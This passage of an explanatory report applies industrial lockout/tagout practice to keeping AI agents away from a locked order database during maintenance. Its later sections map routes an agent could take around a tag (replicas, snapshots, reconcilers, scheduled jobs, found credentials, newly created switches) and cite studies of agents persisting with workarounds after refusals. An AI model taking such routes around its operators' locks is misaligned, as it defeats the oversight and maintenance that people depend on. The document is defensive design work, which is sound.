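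In the US, 29 CFR 1910.147 covers machines in general, and a companion rule, 1910.333, *Selection and use of work practices* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), covers electrical work. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes HSG253, *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2006), a guide for oil, gas and chemical plants. Its consultation draft, *The safe isolation of plant and equipment* (2004), on the website of the UK's pipeline operators' association (UKOPA), explains much of the reasoning behind the guide and describes small accidents that informed it.

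### The procedure in order

The sequence in OSHA's rule and its sample procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Warn everyone who uses the machine, and identify each energy source, its size and the way to control it.
2. Stop the machine with its normal controls.
3. Operate every switch or valve that separates the machine from its sources.
4. Lock each of them in the safe position.
5. Release or restrain any energy still inside.
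6. Test that the machine is dead.
7. Do the work.
8. Clear away tools, check that everybody is out of danger, remove the locks, restore the energy and tell the users.

The mechanic must follow the steps in order. She stops the machine normally before she opens the main switch, because an abrupt power cut can create new hazards. She applies the locks before she drains a pipe, because somebody could otherwise refill it while she is draining it. She tests just before starting work because the test can reveal a mistake in any earlier step, including an energy source that nobody listed.

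Putting the machine back into service takes as much care as isolating it. UKOPA's draft describes an accident in which workers used a valve and vent line to check that they had isolated a 12-inch gas line. They left the valve open, and gas escaped when the line came back up to pressure.

The British draft also recommends postponing work that opens up equipment until a planned shutdown wherever possible, because a plant that is already empty needs far fewer isolations.

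### A machine with three sources

Suppose a mechanic has to change the blade on a packing machine. An electric motor drives the blade. Compressed air at 6 bar closes a clamp beside it and holds a 200-kilogram platform 1.5 meters above the mechanic's hands.

If she locks only the main switch, the motor can't start, but the other two sources are still dangerous. The clamp's piston is 10 centimeters across, so the air pushes on it with about 4,700 newtons (pressure times area, 600,000 × 0.00785), roughly the weight of 480 kilograms. Cutting the electricity could set the clamp moving, because some electrically controlled air valves spring back to a resting position when they lose power. The raised platform stores about 2,900 joules (mass times gravity times height, 200 × 9.8 × 1.5), and it will come down if an air hose fails, even with the main switch off.

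The table gives the treatment that each source needs.

| Source | How she isolates it | What may remain | How she checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains electricity | Locks the main switch off | Charge in the motor's electronics | Presses the start button, then has an electrician measure the voltage |
| Compressed air | Locks the supply valve closed | Air trapped in hoses and cylinders | Opens a vent and reads the pressure gauge |
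| Raised platform | Puts steel props under it | Its weight, now on the props | Looks to see that it is resting on them |

The three sources also interact. If the mechanic vents the trapped air before putting the props in, the platform falls on her. At the end of the job, the platform's weight is on the props, so she may need to turn the air back on and lift the platform before she can take them out. OSHA notes in its sample procedure that some blocks can be removed safely only after the machine has power again.

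Energy can also return during the job. If the air supply valve leaks, pressure builds up again behind a closed vent. OSHA therefore requires workers to keep checking for as long as stored energy could reach a dangerous level. *Control of Hazardous Energy* (2026), the rules of the SLAC accelerator laboratory, goes further by requiring workers to lock a vent or drain valve open on pressurized equipment.

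OSHA lets employers skip the written procedure for a machine only if it meets eight conditions. Three of them are that the machine has a single, easily identified energy source, that a single lock is enough to disable it, and that it holds no dangerous stored energy. The packing machine fails all three. SLAC has a similar rule. A machine with one energy source and no stored energy can qualify for a "simple" lockout, but a second source makes the lockout "complex", which requires a permit and a named person in charge.

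### Why the stop button does not count

OSHA defines an energy isolating device as one that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy". Manual circuit breakers, disconnect switches, valves in pipes and solid blocks all qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and other parts of the control circuit do not.

A stop button sends a signal to the equipment that controls the motor, but electricity still reaches the machine, so a faulty relay, an automatic sequence or a second control panel can start it again. Locking the button blocks only one way of sending the start signal. When the main switch is locked off, no start signal can run the motor, because the motor's current has to pass through that switch.

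UKOPA's draft describes an oil well where workers had made this mistake. To isolate a section of pipe, they closed the wellhead's master valve using a smaller hydraulic valve on a control panel. While they were flushing the pipe with water, somebody operated the hydraulic valve by accident. The master valve opened, a low-pressure hose burst, and oil or gas escaped. For a remotely operated valve like the master valve, the draft calls for isolating the control signal and disabling whatever powers the valve, for example by removing the fuse from its motor.

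An interlock, such as a switch that stops a machine when somebody opens its door, doesn't count either. The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits using these safety devices as a substitute for lockout. An interlock may protect an operator who opens the door briefly, but it is part of the control system, and lockout has to guard against that system failing.

### Energy from the far side

The same electrical rule requires workers to disconnect equipment from all electric energy sources and to test for "backfeed", which is voltage that arrives from an unexpected direction. A switch can cut off the normal supply but leave the other end of the circuit live.

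Backfeed has killed line workers repairing storm damage. A crew opens the switch that feeds a broken power line, so the line should be dead. But in a house farther along, someone has plugged a portable generator into the wiring without disconnecting the house from the network. The transformer on the pole normally lowers the line's voltage, for example from 7,200 volts to 240. It also works in reverse, raising the generator's 240 volts to 7,200 on the line. A worker who touches the wire can die even though the switch is open and nobody has tampered with it.

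A second lock on the same switch would not help, and the crew may have no way of knowing about the generator. Two precautions work without that knowledge. The crew can test the wire where they are about to touch it, and they can ground it, which means connecting it to the earth so that any current has a safer path than through a person. For work near overhead lines, the electrical rule requires grounding as well as disconnection if workers rely on the line being dead. (Utility companies' own lines come under a separate OSHA rule.)

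The spliced power line in OSHA's 1980 survey got past a lock in a similar way.

Neighboring equipment can supply energy too. Where several fans share a system, air from the running ones can spin a fan that has no power. SLAC therefore requires workers to lock out all the fans, or to hold the one they are repairing in place with timber or a chain. Under UKOPA's draft, workers should stop any other part of the plant that could defeat an isolation if it ran, and tell everyone who operates the plant before they start.

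Preparing for a job can add energy sources to a list that was complete when planning began. Brazier's *Degrees of Separation* gives the example of a pig receiver, the chamber at the end of a pipeline that catches a "pig", a device that travels through the pipe to clean or inspect it. Before workers open the door, they have to isolate the chamber from the main pipeline and a smaller bypass line. They also have to drain and vent it, often into closed systems that carry the dangerous contents away. Gas or liquid could come back through any of these systems, so workers have to isolate the chamber from them too.

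### How strong and how wide the boundary must be

The isolation boundary is the full set of points that workers must lock before the job is safe. UKOPA's draft recommends placing these points as close as possible to the equipment, which leaves less fluid to drain and keeps the work in one area where people can watch it. The boundary has to be complete, but making it larger than necessary gives workers more valves to check and more connections they could miss.

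How secure each point must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. The draft divides isolation of pipes and vessels into three categories:

- In positive isolation, workers separate the equipment completely, by removing a piece of pipe or inserting a solid plate.
- In proved isolation, they close valves and use a vent to confirm that the valves hold.
- In non-proved isolation, they close one or two valves and have no way to check them before opening the equipment.

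Double block and bleed, a common form of proved isolation, uses two closed valves in a row with a vent between them. If the first valve leaks, workers can detect the fluid between the valves and release it safely before it gets past the second. The draft normally requires positive isolation for entry into a tank or other confined space, because a person inside may have no time to escape a leak.

A closed valve can also be opened by accident if it isn't secured. In another accident the draft describes, a single closed valve held back a pipe's contents while an operator cleaned a joint. As he leaned in to inspect the joint, he caught the valve's handle and opened it. The draft recommends always locking quarter-turn valves or removing their handles.

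If a lock isn't possible, OSHA allows a tag, but the electrical rule then requires at least one additional safety measure that makes the tag as safe as a lock. The worker can remove a fuse, open a second switch or take the handle off a valve. Someone who overlooks the tag then can't restore the energy just by flipping one switch. SLAC also permits a human guard at the switch, who can have no other duties and may not leave. UKOPA's draft rates a tag alone as the least secure option, with "no security" beyond the procedure, and suggests it only where the work party stays beside the isolating point throughout.

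When the valves closest to the equipment leak, workers may be tempted to extend the isolation boundary outwards to valves that hold, which brings more pipework inside it. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) criticizes oil and gas companies for going ahead with isolations that have several leaking valves and extended boundaries instead of waiting for a shutdown. Before a company departs from its isolation standard, HSE expects it to assess the risk and get approval from a technically competent person who is independent of the operation, usually someone onshore, so the team doing the job can't approve a weaker boundary itself.

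All of this depends on knowing accurately how the plant is laid out. HSE's inspectors have found drawings that don't match the pipework. UKOPA's draft recommends that planners walk around the plant to compare it with the drawings and find every isolating point. At SLAC, each worker on a complex lockout has the right to do the same before starting.

### Testing that the machine is dead

SLAC treats a disconnected machine as live until somebody has tested it. The test has two parts because each part can miss something the other would catch.

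The worker first tries to start the machine with its normal controls. If it starts, she has missed a source or locked the wrong switch. She must then return the controls to off, or the machine may start as soon as power comes back. If the machine doesn't start, the start button could be broken, so the electrical rule also requires a qualified person to test the parts that workers could touch for voltage. Above 600 volts, this person must check the meter immediately before and after the test, since a broken meter can also read zero.

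A test is stronger evidence of isolation than the appearance of a switch or valve. UKOPA's draft describes an operator who thought he had isolated an instrument and began to remove a drain plug, which blew off. The valve was an unusual type that was open when its handle was at right angles to it, and he had thought it was closed.

A good test also doesn't protect workers who aren't told the result. In another case from the draft, workers isolated a section of pipe with double block valves, tested it, and found that the valves leaked and pressure was building up. They didn't tell the next shift, and when two technicians on that shift opened a joint, the escaping fluid injured them.

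The test result is valid only for the time of the test. SLAC requires workers to clear the area before they remove any lock, for example to check a repair by running the machine briefly. They must then replace the lock and repeat the whole test before they go back to work.

### Whose lock it is

At SLAC, nobody may work under another person's lock. Every worker has a red padlock and keeps its only key. If three people are inside a machine and the first to finish removes her lock, two locks still hold the switch off. If they shared one lock, she could restore the power while thinking the others had left.

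For large jobs, a group lockbox achieves the same result with fewer padlocks. If five people working on a system with 12 isolating points each locked every point, they would need 60 padlocks. With a lockbox, the person in charge locks the 12 points, tests the system, puts the 12 keys in a box and locks the box with a master lock. Each of the five then adds a personal lock to the box, for a total of 18. Nobody can get at the keys until the last worker removes her lock. The master lock goes on first and comes off last, which keeps the isolation in place through breaks and shift changes.

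When several crews are involved, OSHA requires the employer to make one person responsible for coordinating them. The employer also needs a procedure for handing protection from one shift to the next.

Sometimes a worker goes home and leaves a lock in place. The OSHA rule normally allows only the person who applied a lock to remove it. An employer may make an exception under a written procedure, which must at least require the employer to confirm that the worker isn't on the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact her, and make sure she knows the lock is gone before she starts work again. Before anyone cuts off the lock, SLAC also requires a supervisor's agreement, a written record of the reasons and a check that it is safe to restore the energy. The rules thus settle in advance who can decide when the holder is away, and they don't give that authority to a colleague who simply needs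 the machine back.

SLAC doesn't allow administrative locks as a worker's only protection, and its rules for them are looser. People use these locks for purposes such as keeping a defective machine switched off. They must not be red, and they can have several keys that a whole group may use. The special procedure for removing an absent worker's lock doesn't apply to them. People who use only administrative locks need just the basic safety orientation, while those who set up a full lockout must pass a practical course every year. A worker who sees an administrative lock therefore can't assume that the person who applied it looked for every energy source, or that nobody else has a key.

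### Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, and 167 people died. HSE's *inspection of loss of containment* lists it among major fires that began with a release of hydrocarbons. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, found that the release most likely came from a pump that two crews had been working on under separate permits. A permit to work is a signed document that authorizes a particular job and lists its precautions. HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (2005) is a British guide to using these permits.

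The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. Workers had shut down pump A for maintenance and cut off its electricity. Under the second permit, contractors had removed the pump's pressure safety valve, which releases fluid if the pressure gets too high, to test it. They didn't put the valve back by the end of the day, and a metal plate covered the open pipe overnight.

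At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the night shift couldn't restart it. They knew about the maintenance on pump A and took steps to bring it back into service, but they didn't know its safety valve was missing. The inquiry concluded that condensate escaped around the plate, which wasn't leak-tight, and exploded at about 22:00. Much of the physical evidence was at the bottom of the sea, so the inquiry reconstructed these events from witnesses, records and experiments.

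The contractors' work was safe only while pump A stayed out of use, so both jobs depended on the same isolation. But the night shift could end that isolation after dealing with only one of the permits. Under a rule like SLAC's, the contractors would have had their own locks on the points that isolated the pump, or on a box holding the keys. The locks wouldn't have made the plate leak-tight, but the night shift would have had to find out whose they were before restarting the pump, and so would have learned that a second job was unfinished.

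### How often people breach the rules

Most evidence on lockout comes from accidents and inspections. It shows how lockouts fail but not how many succeed, so it can't provide a failure rate. In NIOSH and OSHA accident data, the usual problem was a lock that was missing or in the wrong place.

Breaches of isolation rules are common even in industries that know the risks well. HSE describes isolation failures as one of the main causes of oil and gas releases on British offshore installations, and its inspectors still find serious failings. Scott Templeton, one of its principal inspectors, blames people for not following procedures that he considers broadly sound on paper. HSE has also found faults in the paperwork. Some companies' standards are lower than HSG253 requires, and some instructions for applying and removing isolations are vague or missing. Risk assessments often overlook trapped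 fluids and sources of pressure, and electronic systems make it easy to copy an old assessment that doesn't fit the new job.

Brazier similarly finds that companies' procedures often don't adequately prove that valves hold, though the industry itself wrote the original guidance in 1997. In the US, the trade publication Reliamag reports in its *Lockout/Tagout Reference* that inspectors cite employers under the lockout rule most often for failing to document their procedures. These are paperwork violations, which are easier for an inspector to prove than a missed energy source.

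UKOPA's draft separates errors, which people don't intend, from violations, in which they knowingly break a rule. It attributes violations mainly to a desire to get the job done despite obstacles such as time pressure, missing equipment or too few staff. Clear labels and independent checks reduce errors, while violations call for supervision, realistic workloads and an explanation of what each rule is for.

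## How could the same method find the routes around a software resource?

The engineer can trace the routes to the shop's order records much as a mechanic traces the energy that could reach her hands. Adapted to software, the steps in OSHA's rule become:

1. Name the protected effect, without tying it to one tool or database.
2. List everything that could cause it, including scheduled programs and other people's accounts.
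3. Draw the routes as a graph, with a point for each tool, permission or setting and arrows between them.
4. Choose isolating points that together cover every route, and lock them.
5. Drain what is already in motion, such as queued jobs, retries and changes that a reconciler has yet to apply.
6. Try the forbidden change safely and confirm that it fails.

The industrial procedure begins with a warning, which would help here too. A message to everyone responsible for the checkout would have reached the colleague before the agent started work.

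The engineer skipped the first step, which is to state the effect to prevent. The label could have read "no new orders in the records until I have finished", and adding "whichever database holds them" would extend the analysis to replicas and restored copies.

For the second step, she works backwards. An order can enter the records because a program adds it, the cloud provider imports it, or another database that contains it becomes the shop's official one. She asks what could cause each of these, and keeps asking until she reaches something an agent can do.

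The answers depend on the job. Step Change in Safety's *We Maintain Safe Isolation*, written for industrial sites, calls for a plan that fits the task and uses up-to-date information. If the engineer were replacing a failing disk, she would have to trace everything that puts load on it, including reports that only read the records.

### Six routes to the order records

Suppose the orders that customers tried to place during the outage are waiting in a file. The agent has six ways to get them into the records. (SQL, in the first one, is the language that programs use to send commands to a database.)

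| Route | What the agent does | Where a lock would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SQL tool | Adds the orders directly to the database | Database write role |
| 2. Cloud console | Loads the orders with the cloud provider's import function | Control-plane permission on the database |
| 3. Configuration repository and reconciler | Edits the stored description so that the reconciler creates a new account that can write | Control-plane permission on the database |
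| 4. Replica | Promotes the replica, loads the orders there and moves traffic to it | Traffic switch |
| 5. Snapshot | Restores a new database, loads the orders there and moves traffic to it | Traffic switch |
| 6. Scheduled job | Puts the orders in the partner websites' queue, and the job copies them in | Database write role |

The SQL tool and the scheduled job both need the write role, the set of permissions that lets an account add orders. The console and the reconciler both need the control-plane permission, which is the right to administer this database. The traffic switch is the setting that determines which database the shop's programs use for order records. The programs won't use a promoted replica or restored snapshot until someone changes that setting to select it.

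If only the SQL tool shows the engineer's tag, the tag blocks just one of the six routes, even if the agent obeys it perfectly. Locking the write role blocks routes 1 and 6, locking the control-plane permission blocks 2 and 3, and locking the traffic switch blocks 4 and 5. The engineer still has to delete duplicates, so she removes the write role from everyone else and keeps her own access.

The first lock doesn't reliably cover the copies, so routes 4 and 5 need a lock on the switch. Last night's snapshot contains the permissions as they were then, and an agent that administers a promoted replica can probably change its permissions too.

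She should also check variants of each route. For example, the agent could leave the switch alone and give the restored database the tagged database's name. But it would have to rename the tagged database first, which requires the control-plane permission, so the second lock already blocks this variant.

Keeping the checkout closed would not replace any of the three locks, because the agent can load the waiting orders without it.

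### Why two locks are not enough

In graph theory, a cut set is a group of points that together block every route from a start to an end. The three locks form a cut set between the agent and the order records. So do six separate locks on the SQL tool, the console, the repository, replica promotion, snapshot restoration and the partner queue. Every lock in each set is needed, since removing any one would reopen a route, but the first set is smaller because its locks are closer to the records, where several routes have already joined. UKOPA's draft similarly recommends isolating a machine as close to the equipment as possible.

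Closing all the routes takes at least three locks. Route 1 passes through the SQL tool and the write role, route 2 through the console and the control-plane permission, and route 4 through the replica and the traffic switch. No two of these routes share a point, so each needs its own lock.

Menger's theorem, which the mathematician Karl Menger proved in 1927, makes this a general rule. In a finite graph, the smallest number of points that block every route between a start and an end equals the largest number of routes that share no point. (The start and end themselves don't count, and no arrow may join them directly.)

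Half of the theorem is easy to see, because separate routes need separate locks. The less obvious half is that if no cut set has fewer than three locks, the engineer's map must contain three completely separate routes. She can use this to check her work. If she finds three locks that close every route and three routes with nothing in common, she knows that no smaller set of locks would work on that map.

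The theorem assumes that every lock is perfect and equally easy to apply. If some locks are harder to apply than others, she can use a related result, the max-flow min-cut theorem, to find the set that takes the least total effort. If she worries that a lock might fail, she can make each route pass through two, like the paired valves in double block and bleed. For route 6, she could pause the import job and also withdraw its write role.

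### Draining what is already in motion

Air can stay trapped in a machine after somebody closes the supply valve. The software equivalent is work that started or was approved before the locks were applied.

Open connections are easy to overlook. A program often logs in to a database once and keeps the connection for hours. According to MySQL's *When Privilege Changes Take Effect*, the delay before a withdrawn permission stops such a program depends on the kind of permission:

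- A change to permissions on a table or column applies from the program's next request.
- A change to permissions on a whole database applies the next time the program selects that database.
- A change to a password, or to most permissions that cover the entire server, doesn't affect a connected program at all. It applies only to new connections.

If the scheduled job's account has server-wide permission to write, the engineer could withdraw that permission at 14:00 and still find new orders at 14:30, because open connections can keep their old rights. She has to close those connections after she changes the permissions. If she closes them first, the programs may reconnect with the same rights.

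Scheduled jobs can also keep running after a resource is locked. Kubernetes' *CronJob* describes a setting that suspends a repeating job, but the setting doesn't affect runs that have already started, so the engineer has to wait for the current import to finish or stop it herself. Withdrawing the write role would make later imports fail, but a badly written job might remove orders from the queue before trying to store them, so suspending the job as well is safer.

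Changes can be waiting in the configuration repository too. Flux's *Kustomization* gives an example in which Flux, a reconciler similar to Argo CD, reapplies the stored description every ten minutes. Flux can also retry a failed attempt on a separate schedule. If somebody saved a change to the database's description shortly before the lock went on, Flux may keep trying to apply it all afternoon. The lock blocks each attempt, but once the engineer removes it, the next attempt will succeed.

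Flux can pause this work, but a pause lasts only if nothing at a higher level can cancel it. Sylva is a software project that used Flux to manage its clusters. Its bug report *HelmReleases un-suspended during workload-cluster delete hooks* describes a cleanup job that suspended several installed applications so that Flux wouldn't remove their resources. None was still suspended by the end of the job, because a higher-level Flux object managed the applications, and Flux erased the pause each time it reapplied that object's description. The job then failed while uninstalling one of them. The engineer should therefore place a pause at the highest level that can rewrite the database's settings, or lock the control-plane permission so that no level can rewrite them.

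She will have to safely release whatever she holds back. When somebody lifts the suspension on a Kubernetes job that has no starting deadline, the runs it missed start immediately. Like the edits that Elastic's controller saves up during a pause, the queued orders could go through during a brief unlock for a test and end up in the half-sorted records. At the end of the maintenance, she should check what is waiting before she removes each lock.

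### Trying the forbidden change

The two-part test in the Code of Federal Regulations, checking first the controls and then the parts themselves, also works in software. The engineer can usually set up the test so that nothing happens if a lock turns out to be open.

For the write role, she tries to add a marked test order inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together. If the lock works, the database rejects the order. Otherwise, she cancels the transaction, which removes the order. For the traffic switch, she tries to set it to the address it already has. A working lock blocks the request, and if the lock fails, the address stays the same. She can also try saving the database's current settings again, after checking that saving them doesn't trigger a restart.

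She needs to run these tests from the accounts that would do the work, including those of the import job and the reconciler, because they may be allowed to do things that the agent's account is not.

Some platforms offer trials that change nothing. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018) proposed a dry run, which developers have since built. The server runs its usual checks on a requested change and reports whether it would have succeeded, without making it. AWS has a simulator that evaluates permissions without sending a request to the service. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* warns that the simulator's results can differ from the live system. For example, it doesn't support one type of organization-wide policy, and it can give different answers when one role is used to take on another. AWS recommends checking the live environment afterwards.

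A failed test is good evidence only if it failed because of the lock. The engineer's test order might fail because she mistyped a password or the network is down. Just as an electrician checks the meter before and after a high-voltage test, the engineer can run her test before she applies the lock, when it should succeed, and again afterwards, when it should fail. She can then run it on an unlocked practice database to confirm that the test still works. The error message should also mention permissions, since a timeout could have many causes.

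These trials cover only the routes on her map. To catch others, she can watch the records, just as a line crew tests the wire where they are about to touch it. If she counts orders for 40 minutes and no new ones appear, the half-hourly import is probably under control, along with anything else that runs at least that often. A job that runs once a day could still add orders later. It is easy to keep checking in software, since a small program could count the orders every minute and alert the engineer if the number rises.

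### Two ways to break the example

The three locks close all six routes only if they apply to every account except the engineer's. If she instead removes the three permissions only from the agent's account, routes 1, 2, 4 and 5 close, but route 3 stays open because it uses the reconciler's account, and route 6 because it uses the import job's. If the shop also keeps its traffic switch in the configuration repository, the reconciler can move the switch for the agent, which reopens routes 4 and 5. Four of the six routes are then open, even though the agent's account has lost all three permissions.

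An agent may also use credentials it finds elsewhere, as happened with the token at PocketOS. The engineer can't list every account an agent might use, so she should list who may still get through each lock and refuse everyone else.

The map can also change after she has drawn it. Suppose the agent is allowed to create a second traffic switch. It could then restore a snapshot, load the waiting orders, point the new switch at the restored database and set the shop's programs to use that switch. This seventh route bypasses all three locks. The original switch hasn't moved, so her test of it would still succeed. The new route shares no point with routes 1, 2 and 4, so the minimum rises to four locks. The fourth could go on the right to create switches or on the setting that determines which switch the programs use.

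Agents can often create new routes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that a successful request can give an agent a new credential, account, server or even another agent. The agent may also get more than it asked for. In one of their examples, a task is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one read-only server. The payment, amount and receipt are all in order, so anyone checking the purchase would approve it. But the server comes with an administrator's credential, which gives the agent routes that nobody had mapped.

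Zhu and Wang note that calculating which rights an agent might eventually acquire is an undecidable problem, which means that no procedure can give the right answer for every possible system. The engineer may still be able to calculate them for a particular system. Zhu and Wang limit their own method to kinds of resources whose effects a program can work out, and the engineer could similarly keep her map finite by preventing the agent from creating accounts, servers and switches that afternoon.

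### Where the comparison with a plant is weakest

A plant's pipes are fixed in place and usually shown on a drawing. Adding a pipe takes planning, money and labor, while an agent can connect two programs in seconds. The difference is partly one of degree, because plants change too. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* warns that a modification can affect distant parts of a plant and calls for accurate records of every change. But plants change slowly enough for people to keep up. OSHA requires employers to inspect their lockout procedures at least once a year. In a busy software company, a map of routes could be out of date within hours.

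Since 1990, OSHA has also required new machines to come with isolating devices that can take a lock. Software has no general rule like this. The shop's traffic switch might be a single setting that an administrator can protect, or an address that developers have copied into a dozen programs. In the second case, the engineer has to lock a dozen places or change the software first.

Agents also differ from energy because they may look for another route when one is locked, which makes an incomplete set of locks much less useful. Suppose five of the six routes are locked and the agent picks one at random. An agent that gives up after a refusal gets through one time in six, while one that keeps trying new routes always gets through. Agents persisted like this in the locked-file tests, so an instruction to stop and report would make even an incomplete boundary more useful.

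An agent's plan also determines which permissions it needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to produce a report. It could process approved records locally, or it could retrieve more data and send it to an outside analysis service, which requires much more access. A company that looks only at the second plan could conclude that the task itself requires this access. In the shop, somebody could likewise conclude that reopening the checkout requires permission to promote the replica, and grant that permission, which would give the agent a route around the tag.

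This flexibility can also help the engineer. An agent that looks for alternatives might find one it could use with her agreement, such as holding new orders in a separate database. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests that if the system finds none, it could ask for a limited extra permission, offer a reduced result or seek clarification. The engineer could also have an agent with read-only access search for routes before she starts work. It might find some that she missed, though finding nothing new wouldn't prove that her map is complete.

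### What dependency maps and infrastructure plans can reveal

The engineer can use existing tools to help draw her map. Many companies have tools that show which programs communicate with one another, and an infrastructure tool such as Terraform can list the changes it is about to make. Each source covers only part of what she needs.

Watching network traffic can produce one kind of map. In *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, Trivedi and Pranava (2026) recorded connections in the operating system, without changing the programs that made them. In three minutes, they found 32 links among 20 services, and their method identified every service correctly. They had built the test system themselves and sent steady traffic through it, so the result is weak evidence that the method would find links that programs rarely use. Recording also slowed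 a busy machine, raising its typical response time from 112 to 542 milliseconds.

Even a perfect traffic map shows only past traffic. If nobody has ever promoted the shop's replica, no customer's order has gone to it, so route 4 is missing from the map. The import job appears only if it ran during the recording. To find unused routes, the engineer has to look at permissions, and the AWS simulator is more useful here because it can test an action that nobody has tried.

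Another method, tracing, attaches an identifier to each request and follows it from program to program. The identifier can get lost on the way, which breaks the trace. *Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports at least one such break in 673 of 1,133 services at a major video platform. The breaks tend to occur where a program hands work to a custom queue or a background worker. The work continues, but the records don't show which request started it. Route 6 involves this kind of handoff, so a trace might show the import job writing orders without showing that they came from the checkout.

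A missing link is hard to recognize because some work does start on its own. When Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls with no visible origin, 53 percent were independent of any user's request or deliberately separate from it. Only 16 percent belonged to a request whose identifier had gone missing, and the rest had other causes, such as configuration mismatches. The team also used an AI system to find and repair breaks in these records. Over 112 days, the share of calls with a break that needed fixing fell from 20 to 9 percent.

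Documents and deployment files have the opposite weakness, since they show what people intended. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) notes that such files can miss retries, fallbacks and background jobs, which the engineer has to drain. Both kinds of map also go out of date. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) reports that the connections among services in real systems keep changing, and that the traces are often missing a lot of data.

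A Terraform plan, the list of changes Terraform is about to make, is more precise but narrower. It could show the engineer a second orders database before it exists, or a pending change that would replace the tagged one. It won't show a snapshot that an agent restores through the console, an order that arrives through the data plane, or an edit somebody makes to the files after she reads the plan.

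*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) maps routes through other agents and programs in a deliberately cautious way. It connects two agents if one can write something the other can read, or if they can exchange messages. A chain of these connections means the first agent could influence the last, even if it never has. If the engineer treated the import job as one of these agents, she would find route 6, because the job reads the queue that the first agent can write to. She would also find many chains that no order could travel along, and checking them all would take time.

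Mathematical checks can't make up for gaps in the map. *FAVA* (2026) uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, to look for forbidden paths in a graph of permissions and data. Its guarantee applies only to the finite graph that the system has recorded and validated. Adding a missing connection can reveal a forbidden path but can never remove one, so gaps in the map can only make the system look safer to the engineer than it is.

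## Which controls can close those routes, and what do they cost?

Locks at the three isolating points would protect the engineer's repair, but few people will map the routes for a job that takes one afternoon. Controls that take less effort close fewer routes. The table lists six controls, from weakest to strongest, and compares them on the six routes she found: the SQL tool, the cloud console, the reconciler, the replica, the snapshot and the scheduled job.

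| Control | Routes it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tag with a purpose, boundary, holder and expiry | Any of the six, if the agent reads the tag and obeys it | All six for an agent that doesn't |
| A refusal that tells the agent to stop and report | None directly, but it can end the search for another route | Any route on which nothing refuses the agent |
| Tags that pass to copies and templates | None by force, but the agent now meets the notice on the replica, the snapshot and the stored description | All six for an agent that ignores tags |
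| Admission rules on every create and change request | Console, reconciler, replica, snapshot | SQL tool and scheduled job, which only write data |
| Credentials withdrawn from the agent | SQL tool, console, replica, snapshot | Reconciler and scheduled job, which use their own accounts |
| Locks at the three isolating points, with the engineer holding the key | All six | Routes missing from her map |

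Together, admission rules and withdrawn credentials leave only the scheduled job able to add orders, and the engineer can pause that job by hand.

### What to write on the tag

The engineer's longer label bans new orders, names two routes and permits reports, but it still lacks a reason, a name and a date. She could add, "I am removing duplicate orders, in this database and any copy, and expect to finish at 16:00 on 5 January. Only J. Whitlock (ext. 4417) can release this."

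The reason on the tag helps the agent judge routes she didn't list, and the name gives it somebody to ask. The date keeps an old copy from misleading people months later. Since 16:00 is only an estimate, an agent that reads the tag at 16:05 should check with her before it goes ahead.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested a similar notice. Agents had to check a server's free disk space, but the server displayed a notice refusing access when they connected. In some runs, the agent's instructions said the owner had authorized the check, but Claude Code agents treated the notice as the higher authority and still declined. This is encouraging for the engineer, because the colleague may also tell the agent to go ahead. However, the agents were refusing a check that rarely harms anyone, and a notice that states its purpose could let such checks through. The agents also had no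 obvious second source for the figure, so the test is weak evidence about workarounds.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

An instruction to stop and report ended the workarounds in CircumEval. The engineer can't edit the colleague's request, but whoever runs the shop's platform can put the same instruction in the error message that a lock returns.

The type of error a lock returns also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) separates errors by what the agent should do next. After a permission denial, the agent should stop calling the tool and tell the user. After a "file not found" error, no single response is correct, because the agent may need another path, another command or a person's help. A lock that hides the database or lets requests time out therefore encourages the agent to try another route.

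Explaining refusals reduces repeated attempts. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, explaining each refusal cut the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later got accepted by meeting the missing requirement, such as obtaining confirmation, rose from 5.5 percent to only 9.1 percent. *MetaPermit* (2026) tested refusals without explanations on MiniMax-M2.7. The agent was refused at least once more in 70 percent of cases after a bare "Tool call denied", and in 77 percent after a refusal with no message.

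These figures count repeated refusals, which may stop because the agent has found an open route. *KAIJU* (2026) objects to explanations because a model that learns why a call failed can rephrase it, try other tools or probe the rule's limits. KAIJU therefore returns only a generic failure. That makes sense if an attacker may control the agent. In the shop, the likelier problem is an eager agent that mistakes a lock for a fault, and a generic failure encourages that mistake. The message can give the lock's purpose and holder without listing which routes have locks.

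*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a good example of such a message. When its system blocks an email, it explains that the email would leak sensitive data and tells the agent not to write to any external address. That instruction covers the effect as well as the blocked call. The shop's version could read: "New orders must not enter the records by any route until J. Whitlock releases them. Stop, and tell your user to call ext. 4417."

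The instruction needs to tell the agent explicitly to escalate as well as stop. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), agents faced impossible tasks and could stop or escalate to a person. Anthropic's Fable normally escalated before stopping, but when the prompt told it to stop if the tests were flawed, it more often stopped without escalating. An agent that does this in the shop leaves the checkout down with nobody looking into it.

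Some products instead respond to a block by having the agent try another approach. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a block redirects Claude in this way, and that repeated blocks eventually bring up a permission prompt for the user. This works well when the agent has chosen a dangerous way to do something harmless. With a maintenance tag, the other approach may be the problem, and the prompt goes to the colleague, who can't release the tag.

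### Tags that follow the data

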